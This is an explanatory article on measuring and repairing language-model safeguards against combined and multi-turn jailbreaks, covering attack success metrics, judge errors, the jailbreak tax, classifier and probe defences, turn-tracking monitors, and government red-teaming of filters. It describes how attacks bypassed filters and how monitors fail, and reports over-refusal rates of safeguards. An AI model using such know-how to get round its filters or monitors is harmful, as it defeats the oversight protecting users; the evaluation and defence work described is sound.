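Researchers have begun to use covering arrays on language models, but mainly to test ordinary performance. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* describes a version that covers different orders of items instead of different values. The researchers rearranged the answer options in multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found many inconsistencies with relatively few tests. Other researchers have used pairwise sets to choose which words in a sentence to replace with synonyms. Neither approach tests whether safeguards hold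 against combined jailbreak techniques.

A related approach measures how much of the model a set of tests exercises. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, point out that safety testing relies on fixed collections of prompts and has no systematic way to judge whether a collection is adequate. Coverage measures for smaller neural networks require too much computation for large language models and pick up a great deal of activity unrelated to safety, so they base theirs on the model's internal representations. This could help an evaluator notice when many differently worded attacks test much the same thing.

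### How often do real attacks mix techniques?

Evaluators could spend their budgets better if they knew which combinations attackers use. They could test the common ones thoroughly and sample the rest. The totals in several recent collections don't provide this information, although they may appear to, because they count other things.

One way is to draw on the work of experienced attackers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, government red-teamers and published research. The jailbreaks range from single techniques to elaborate combinations, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. That doesn't mean two thirds of real attackers use ciphers, because the researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range, and the bounty programme and the red-teamers supplied attacks made for well-defended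 systems. A jailbreak that uses a cipher also isn't necessarily a combination.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing how people attack when they choose their own techniques. The researchers gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and labelled every technique in the resulting 1,364 conversations. The labels allow for combinations of techniques, and the researchers note that people often mix role-play and fictional settings with other approaches.

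Any share calculated from these conversations would describe students on one course attacking one small model on set tasks. Some of those tasks, such as provoking a false statement, have little to do with getting past a safeguard. The share would also depend on whether techniques were counted per conversation or per message. The conversations contain about three attacking messages on average, so a student who tried role-play, failed and then tried flattery would have used two techniques in the conversation without combining them in a message.

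The largest total, 114,000 prompts, is the furthest from a count of real attacks. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) describe the prompts as built with strategies "in the wild". They took 912 strategies from an existing collection and applied each one to the same 125 harmful requests, so every strategy appears 125 times, however often attackers use it.

AI companies are better placed to find out how often real users combine techniques, because they already monitor those users' attempts. They could publish the share of detected attacks that combine techniques, counted separately by message and by conversation. These figures would still omit attacks that the monitoring missed, which may include the more unusual combinations.

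## How can a real combination effect be told from extra attempts or a lenient judge?

Even if companies published how many attacks combine techniques, the counts wouldn't show whether combining them helped. A customer who mixes a story, Welsh and a claim to be the manager has probably also made many attempts. A judge that sometimes mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one will make more of these mistakes as it reads more replies. Evaluators need to rule out both explanations before concluding that the combination helped.

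### Forms of attack success rate

Suppose the shop's engineer writes 20 forbidden requests and sends each one five times. The assistant gives six harmful replies, three to one request and one each to three others. Six of the 100 attempts worked, so the average success rate per attempt is 6%. But four of the 20 requests worked at least once, so the rate for any success in five attempts is 20%. If the engineer had sent five different wordings of each request instead of repeating one, that second figure would be the rate for any success among variants.

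Luo and Han define the three forms in this way, where I is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d stands for a goal, n for an attempt and v for a variant:

average per attempt = Σ_d Σ_n I(d,n) / (D × N)

any success in N attempts = Σ_d max_n I(d,n) / D

any success among V variants = Σ_d max_v I(d,v) / D

D is the number of goals, and "max" is 1 if at least one try worked. The paper's own measure merges the last two forms. Within each family of attacks, every attack gets the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times.

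The choice of form can change a result enormously. An attack that works 2% of the time on every goal will succeed at least once in 50 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

One paper could therefore report 2% and another 64% for the same attack. But the second figure also depends on how the successes are spread across goals. If an attack always works on two goals out of 100 and never on the others, its average is also 2%, but 50 tries at each goal will still succeed on only 2% of them.

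Repeating a request raises compliance much more in some models than in others. When Luo and Han repeated plain harmful requests, Vicuna complied with 58% of them within five attempts and 98% within 80, while GPT-4o's rate rose only from 7% to 11%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of repetition on each model, because a formula that assumes independent attempts may be badly wrong.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave two jailbreaks unequal numbers of attempts. The new jailbreak scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and the established one scored 31%, but the new one could use the best of 392 replies to each request, while the established one got a single reply. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two scores can't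 show which jailbreak is better.

To test repetition alone, they also sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to vary more than usual, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

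Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The 83% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger, but the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, so the choice of requests doesn't explain why most jailbreaks did worse than simple repetition.

### A two-by-two test

To find out whether two techniques work better together, an evaluator can test four versions of the same goals: the plain request, technique A alone, technique B alone, and both. Here are some invented results, with one attempt per goal in each version:

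| | Without B | With B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without A | 1% | 5% |
| With A | 4% | 30% |

An attacker who tried A once and then B once would succeed on

1 − (0.96 × 0.95) = 8.8%

of the goals if the successes were independent. The assumption hardly matters here, because the total must lie between 5% (if A works only where B does) and 9% (if they never work on the same goal). The combined attack reached 30% with half as many attempts. Extra attempts can't explain the remaining 21 percentage points, so they are an interaction effect.

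Now suppose the same 30% came from ten attempts per goal. A combined attack that works on 3.5% of attempts would reach 30% in ten independent tries, and 3.5% is lower than the success rate of either technique alone. Ten tries of B by itself would reach 40%, so combining the techniques made the attack weaker.

The right baseline for a combined attack is the best result an attacker could get in the same number of attempts without combining techniques. The attacker might get that result by repeating the plain request, repeating the better technique or dividing the attempts between the two.

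A researcher may instead want to know whether one technique makes the other more effective. Statisticians often measure this using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the table, A multiplies the odds by about four and B by about five. If each multiplied the odds by the same amount with or without the other, the combined attack would succeed about 18% of the time. Its actual success rate exceeds that prediction by 12 points instead of 21. Evaluators should choose the prediction before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever makes the effect look larger.

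The results also need error bars. With 100 goals, the 95% confidence interval for the combined attack runs from about 22% to 40%. The intervals for A and B end at about 10% and 11%, and even if those were the true rates, trying each once would be expected to succeed on only 20% of goals. With 20 goals, the same percentages would be weak evidence, because six successes (30%) would have an interval from about 15% to 52%, and a single success would have one from 1% to 24%.

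These intervals should depend on the number of goals, because ten attempts at one goal share whatever makes that goal easy or hard. NIST's AI 800-3 report of February 2026 demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method suited to such grouped data. When applied to results from 22 leading AI models, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Those results came from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, but repeated attacks on a fixed set of goals produce similarly grouped data.

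Searching for the best combination can also produce false positives. If an evaluator tests 200 pairs of techniques and none has a real interaction effect, about ten will look significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should retest the best pairs on goals that weren't used to choose them.

Few studies report all four cells. AgentHarm's comparison of chat and agents, with and without a jailbreak, is an exception.

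### Five conversation attacks under the same rules

Multi-turn attacks are especially hard to compare because each usually has its own retry limits and its own judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published attacks in a common framework and ran them on 159 goals from HarmBench.

They first gave each attack its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model per goal. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges, adapted from the original attacks, to all agree. The table shows the share of goals on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

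| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

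Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of these methods, rose from fourth place to first, and Chain of Attack fell from first to third. ActorBreaker's drop came more from the smaller budget, while Foot-In-The-Door lost four fifths of its successes when the other judges also had to agree.

The changes also affect how safe a model looks. With the original settings, the most successful attack on GPT-5 worked on 81.1% of goals. The highest success rate fell to 37.7% when all three judges had to agree, and to 25.2% when the budget was also limited.

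Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Crescendo did five points better against GPT-4o with fewer exchanges, and the smaller budget can't plausibly have caused the improvement. With 159 goals, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. It could also produce Crescendo's 7.5-point lead over XTeaming, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The controls favour some attacks over others. Banning restarts puts attacks designed to restart at a disadvantage, so the last column is a better guide to what a hurried attacker could do than to what a patient one could. Requiring three judges to agree removes many false alarms, but it also means a real success is rejected if just one judge is too strict.

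Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an attack needs varied strategies. They compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy, where the conversations differed only by chance, with runs that each followed a different strategy prepared in advance. They kept the rest of the attack the same. The single strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs, while the varied strategies took more runs to reach about the same rate.

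Swapping parts between attacks showed that the method of writing messages mattered most. The methods for revising failed messages and deciding when to retry made a moderate difference. When the researchers combined strong parts from two of the attacks, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. All three attacks had controlled budgets and the same judge.

Sceptics suspect that many reported improvements from elaborate attacks come from more attempts or easier marking, and the reshuffled rankings support that view. But a larger budget can't explain the 19 wins, so the design of an attack also matters. It is less clear whether the winning parts strengthen each other, because each might contribute separately. The comparison on 21 models covered only three of the four combinations in a two-by-two test, leaving out the attack made from the remaining parts.

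The success of plain repetition is bad news for a developer, because repeating one strategy takes an attacker less effort than inventing twenty. However, account monitoring may spot the repetition more easily.

### How judge errors distort the comparison

Suppose an attack's true success rate is a. If the judge misses a share m of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the expected measured rate is

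measured rate = (1 − m)a + f(1 − a)

For FAR.AI's judges, m was 23.6% and f was 2.3%. These error rates would turn the invented results of 4%, 5% and 30% into 5.3%, 6.0% and 24.5%. The separate results would then predict a combined rate of 11.0% instead of 8.8%. The measured interaction effect would be under 14 points instead of the true 21, an underestimate of more than a third.

The opposite error, flagging a harmless reply as harmful, becomes more serious with many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts at a goal have a 69% chance of producing at least one false success. A model that never gave a harmful answer could appear to fail on 69% of goals. Real mistakes tend to concentrate on borderline replies, so the distortion would usually be smaller. FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak also limits the distortion,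 because one misjudged reply isn't enough for an attack to qualify.

A judge can also distort a comparison between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured attack success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

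The human labels in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* offer some protection against this. The judges missed 24.7% of real successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so misses probably didn't distort the comparison between those two much. The Claude and GPT models in the sample rarely gave harmful answers, so there were few real successes to use in measuring how often the judges missed them.

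The judges' error rates also varied by subject. They wrongly counted 7.6% of failed attempts about chemical weapons as successes, compared with under 3% in every other domain, and missed 11.4% of real successes in cyber.

Human labels aren't perfect either. Two people independently labelled a fifth of FAR.AI's sample and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team later rechecked every answer on which the judges and the human label disagreed. This could only reduce the number of disagreements, so the published error rates may be slightly too low.

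Combined attacks make judging harder because they tend to produce stranger replies. If the assistant answers in Welsh verse, a judge may miss the discount code or mistake nonsense for it. When these errors are more common with two techniques than with one, they can hide an interaction effect or create a false one. People should check a sample of replies from each of the four cells, because the judge's overall accuracy could hide differences in error rates between them.

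### Is a jailbroken answer any use?

The judge may be right that a model complied even though the model's answer is wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this without assessing weapons instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions in maths and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct.

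They also reworded some maths problems to sound dangerous, for instance by making them about counting bombs, so that a model's existing safeguards would refuse them. As a control, they wrote versions about things like unicorns and kept only the problems whose control version the model could still solve. This reduced the risk of blaming a jailbreak for errors caused by the odd wording.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

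tax = (U₀ − U_J) / U₀

U₀ is the accuracy before the model was made to refuse, and U_J is the accuracy of the answers that got past the refusals. If a model normally gets 90% right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied greatly, even between attacks that got past refusals about equally often. Some had almost no tax, while one that heavily rewrote the request reduced maths accuracy by up to 92%. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore pose very different risks.

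A year later, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Stronger models lost less partly because they could decode disguised requests that weaker ones misread.

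The two studies are compatible. Nikolić and colleagues tested older models, mostly from the Llama 3.1 family, and both studies found that how much capability a model loses when jailbroken depends heavily on the attack. The later result matters more for current safety decisions, because the most capable models could do the most damage. Anthropic's researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making such models much less capable.

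That advice is based mainly on multiple-choice questions, and only on Claude models. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the most demanding benchmark and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore answer questions nearly as well as usual but do poorly on a long project.

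Combined attacks may reduce the accuracy of a model's answers more than single attacks do, since jailbreaks that added more text to the request generally caused larger drops in accuracy. If the invented combination lost a third of its value this way, its 30% would be equivalent to about 20% in useful answers. That would still be more than double the 8.8% from separate tries, but a larger loss could cancel the advantage. A large loss isn't inevitable, because the strongest automated attack in Anthropic's study reduced the best model's accuracy by only about 2%.

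### What a report needs to state

Official guidance covers parts of this problem. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

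*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members include the US and the UK. The guide tells evaluators to score every model's outputs by the same criteria and to check automated judges against people on a representative sample. Evaluators may vary the prompts between models to find each one's best performance. These rules would suit jailbreak tests well, but the guide explicitly excludes red teaming.

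*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then describe the safeguards and gather evidence that they work. The evidence can come from testing safeguards individually or all together, and outside experts should produce or review it. Developers should also plan regular reassessments and explain why the evidence is sufficient. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects such evidence to a decision about the system.

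NIST's draft is more useful for making a number reliable, and the UK principles for deciding what the number has to prove. But the five UK steps don't set an attacker's budget or a baseline for combined attacks, and NIST's draft is about benchmarks. To make a claim about a combined attack checkable, a report should give:

- the form of attack success rate, and whether it counts goals or attempts;
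- the attempts, turns, restarts and queries allowed per goal, and how many versions the evaluators tried while developing the attack;
- results for the plain request, each technique alone and the combination, on the same goals and with the same budget;
- confidence intervals that treat the goal as the unit;
- the judge's rates of missed and false successes for each model and technique;
- whether the answers were correct, or a statement that nobody checked;
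- the version of the system, the date, and which safeguards were switched on.

Averages should come with separate results for each kind of harm, since a single average can cover both harmless emails and data theft, as in CAISI's hijacking tests.

An evaluator who only wants a flaw fixed needs much less evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can be used just to show that a failure is possible, and one reproducible jailbreak is enough for that. The shop's engineer can send the supplier a single conversation in which the assistant reveals the code, without working out how often this happens.

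## Which repairs close these gaps, and what do they cost ordinary users?

If the engineer reports a conversation that reveals the discount code, the supplier of the shop's model could block that exact conversation the same day, but another customer might get the code by changing a few words. A lasting repair has to address the underlying weakness, and the type of repair needed depends on what that weakness is.

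| Weakness | Repair | Likely cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| A reply looks harmless without the question | A filter that reads both | More computing |
| Harm builds up over several turns | A monitor that carries risk forward | Delay, and false alarms that end a conversation |
| The model understands a disguised request but the filter doesn't | A detector that uses the model's internal state | More false alarms on scientific questions |
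| The model learned to refuse mostly from single messages | Safety training on whole conversations | Possibly more refusals |
| Text on a web page overrides the owner's instructions | A fixed order of priority among instructions | The model may ignore useful instructions in a document |
| Permissions are dangerous together | Limits on which ones an agent can hold at once | More confirmations and less automation |

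### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic has published unusually full accounts of building a pair of filters, finding what they missed and rebuilding them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. A model trained only to be helpful used the rules to write harmful and harmless examples. The researchers then translated the examples, paraphrased them or added jailbreak techniques, sometimes making several of these changes at once. They trained one filter to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the guarded model wrote it.

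Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted one that answered all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too high a rate for a commercial product.

A revised version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the human red-teamers had attacked the prototype, not the revised version, so the strong result against people and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its bug bounty programme did produce one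 universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. The input filter could miss a harmful request split up among harmless material, and the output filter could miss a reply that made sense only alongside the question.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the incoming message, then keeps checking the reply in the context of that message. This needed no special training because the existing input filter worked well when they also gave it the reply. They then made the system cheaper in two more steps. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

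| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First design, separate filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

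Testers found two jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, less than half the first design's rate. At the first design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. The three later systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties after the first two rounds, though, so the comparison is still loose. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

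The production version refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the first design. They also compare the production version with the 0.38% rate reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look sevenfold. All these rates count every refusal, so some of the refused users were presumably attackers.

### Signals from inside the model

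The production version is so cheap because it reuses work the protected model has already done. As the model writes, it calculates thousands of internal values, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, turns these into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full filter. The two scores together then determine whether to block the reply.

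Such a probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe has to decide partway through. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. If training penalised the probe equally at every word, it would learn to flag the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's scores for harm were highest. They also averaged its scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word couldn't stop a reply.

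The probe's scores correlated less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters. Both results are consistent with the probe and a filter sharing fewer blind spots than two filters do.

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. It also needs access to the model's internals, so the shop's owner can't add one to a model rented through the supplier's service.

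### Carrying risk from one turn to the next

A filter can read a whole exchange and still treat each turn as a fresh start. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor that carries suspicion forward. One part rates the latest message from 1 to 5. A second looks for signs of escalation in the conversation history, and a third checks whether the model's last reply could have helped someone cause harm. The monitor combines them as

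F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

R is the rating of the latest message. The values h and r are penalties for a suspicious history and a suspicious last reply, and each is zero if nothing looked wrong. The weights α and β set how much each penalty matters. The term in brackets applies the penalties in full when the latest message looks innocent (R = 1) and removes them when it is already alarming (R = 5). "And the staff one?" would get a low rating by itself, but a suspicious history would raise its score.

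The monitor adds a further penalty if the score keeps rising. A medium score makes the model answer more cautiously, and a high one makes it refuse. After one refusal, the model refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested this monitor on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded on 73% to 100% of harmful goals without a defence and on 0.2% to 4.0% with the monitor. In one test on Llama, removing the history check raised attack success from 1.6% to 26.1%. Neither attack was designed to beat the monitor, and Ma and colleagues warn that one that was, or one that spread harmful intent over a much longer conversation, might succeed more often.

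The monitor added about 15 seconds to each turn on one model and 22 on the other. Few customers would wait that long to find out whether a product is in stock. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%, mainly because the monitor reacted to individual words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

Those refusal rates come from single messages, so they don't measure the inconvenience of having the rest of a conversation refused after one false alarm. An honest customer would have to start a new conversation. An attacker could do that too, unless account monitoring carried the suspicion over. The monitor also checks each reply only after the user has received it, which is too late if the reply contained the discount code.

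Monitors that follow risk over several turns can protect less well than a filter designed for single turns. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two other monitors of this kind against five attacks on GPT-4o. One monitor reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.3% to 50.2%, and the other reduced it to 54.2%. The best single-turn filter reduced it to 40.4%.

### Giving the attacker bad feedback

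Gong and colleagues' own defence, D-Judge, disrupts the feedback that automated attacks use. Many of these attacks use a second model to score each reply for harmfulness, then choose the next message based on the score. D-Judge rewords every reply before the user receives it, keeping the meaning the same, so that the second model gives a misleading score. The attack may then continue with an ineffective approach or stop early because it appears to have succeeded. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning.

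D-Judge reduced average attack success to 8.6%. An attack counted as successful only if the model's original reply was harmful. Part of the reduction came from attacks stopping too soon. When the researchers let the strongest attack continue after its judge reported success, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without the defence. The effect also depended on which model the attacker used as a judge. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 in that role, D-Judge reduced success only from 65.2% to 34.8%.

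A person reading the replies would be much harder to fool, because the rewrites keep the meaning. Gong and colleagues also say that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks prepared on a different model and then sent without feedback. D-Judge therefore defends against one kind of automated search without fixing the weakness that the search would have found.

The rewriter also rewrites every honest user's answers. GPT-4's average score on a test of conversation quality fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, but an AI model grades that test, and the rewriting may have made its grades less accurate. GPT-4's ability to follow precise instructions hardly changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one) and needs an average of 1.5 tries in ordinary conversations, so a 500-token answer would take about four seconds longer.

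The rewriter can also interfere with other safeguards. In one test, 58.4% of its rewrites passed the check on meaning and changed the verdict of the safety filter Llama Guard from safe to unsafe. A company that rewrote replies before filtering them would cause false alarms, so it would need to run the filter first.

### Training, priorities and permissions

Filters and monitors don't change how the model itself behaves. Developers can also train the model on attacks that unfold over many turns, so that it learns to reconsider a task it has already begun. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's result and says in its safety overview for the model that the improvement extends to longer runs. Both results come from the company's own tests.

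Developers also train the model to rank instructions by source. Their company's rules come first, followed by the shop owner's instructions, the customer's, and then any text the model finds on a web page. In GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions take priority over the confirmation rules a business can set. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends strengthening this ranking, using independent filters, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals.

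With a reliable order of priority, instructions in a newsletter couldn't make the assistant send out the shop's prices. The order wouldn't help much when a customer makes a harmful request directly, because customers are entitled to ask for things. It can also complicate ordinary requests. If the owner asks the assistant to follow the packing instructions in a supplier's email, the assistant has to work out that the owner has given that email some authority.

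Training can only make a mistake less likely, so for serious harms it is safer to limit what a mistake can do. To prevent the price leak, the shop's owner could divide the work between two assistants so that neither has access to both strangers' emails and the prices. Or the software could let one assistant read both, but then require the owner's approval before anything leaves the shop.

The separation makes the assistant less convenient for the owner. If it can't read a supplier's email and check next month's prices in the same session, it can't answer the supplier's question about those prices. Frequent approval requests also lose their value if the owner starts approving them without looking. The separation has to cover the whole product too, because software flaws can give an agent access beyond its listed permissions, as happened in the ChatGPT agent case.

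### Testing the parts, then the whole

A company can test such repairs itself, but it may overlook the same things it overlooked when designing them. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while the company was still building them. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

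OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and access to the AI monitors' reasoning. It also switched off selected safeguards so that the institute could examine the others separately. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again.

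This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Tests of the full product were especially useful because they revealed routes by which harmful material could enter or leave without any moderation check, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

An outside tester would have struggled to find many of these problems. When a product refuses a request, an outsider usually can't tell which safeguard stopped it. If the input filter blocks everything the tester sends, nobody will notice a broken output filter until someone gets past the input filter. Switching off the input filter exposes the fault immediately. Outsiders also risk having their accounts banned, whereas OpenAI turned off bans for the institute.

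The same advantages make the results a poor guide to how easily a criminal would succeed. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably have been banned before finishing.

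Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Unlike a plain refusal, a score shows whether a blocked attack came close to succeeding. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack. In its own short account, the AI Security Institute says its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of both companies' safeguards.

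Developers rushing to release a model can easily miss the final retest. The Decoder reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Even a filter that works perfectly may be badly connected to the rest of the system. During the attacks on Anthropic's 2025 prototype, an apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output filter had flagged the response.

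### What honest users pay

The combinations of safeguards that Luo and Han recommend can quickly increase the number of harmless requests that get blocked. They sent 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous to two newer models. Without the added safeguards, none of these requests was blocked on either model.

| Safeguards | Attack success removed | Harmless requests blocked | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
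|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two input guards | 90.4% / 84.8% | 1.2% / 1.2% | −6.3% / −10.1% | none |
| Two input and two output guards | 92.3% / 96.1% | 8.0% / 7.2% | −1.9% / −2.5% | 0.48 s |
| Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 100% / 96.3% | 7.6% / 8.0% | +1.4% / −0.5% | 2.16 s |

*In each pair, the first figure is for GPT-5.4-mini and the second for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luo and Han measured the delay on a different model, Llama 3 8B.*

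On GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest combination removed the last tenth of attack success but blocked 19 of the 250 harmless requests instead of three. Some of these were extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. But the combination that blocked the fewest borderline requests reduced the quality of ordinary answers the most. An evaluator who measured only blocked requests or only answer quality could easily recommend the wrong combination.

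The 8% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because borderline requests make up a small part of ordinary traffic. But they may make up much of what a toxicologist asks. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. If a filter wrongly blocked 8% of a researcher's questions at random, a session of 20 questions would have about an 81% chance of at least one refusal. The average refusal rate over all users can therefore be low even when the people with the best reasons to ask are refused often.

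OpenAI acknowledges this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. A user whose request is blocked can easily retry it on a less capable model. This is a reasonable compromise for a student, but less so for an engineer who needs the best model to find a flaw before an attacker does. OpenAI also reserves some of the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders. Such schemes help researchers who can prove who they are, but will probably be harder on independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

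Monitoring across conversations reduces users' privacy. To connect today's question with one from last week, a company has to keep both, or at least a record of what they were about, and link them to the same person. A mistake can then affect that person's later conversations. OpenAI has trained Astra to behave more strictly with users flagged as potentially high-risk, so a novelist wrongly flagged for researching a poisoning might get a more cautious answer to an unrelated question.

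Sharma and colleagues paid contractors to supply harmless training examples instead of using customers' conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. If so, users might have to give up some privacy to get fewer false alarms.

Users also pay indirectly for the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 AI chip.

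### Did the repair fix the weakness or only the attack?

After a repair, developers check whether the reported attack still works, but this shows only whether they have fixed that example. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 passed this test, yet the UK institute still expected further testing to find similar attacks.

A better test uses attacks that played no part in the repair. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from their filters' training examples. Some were new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. The filters' success on this set is good evidence that they had learned more than a list of known attacks. The result may slightly overstate their performance, because the researchers chose the filters' cut-off points using jailbreak attempts that may have included the held-out ones. The researchers also found that training on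 a wider variety of transformations made the filters more robust, which suggests that developers should vary a reported attack widely before training on it.

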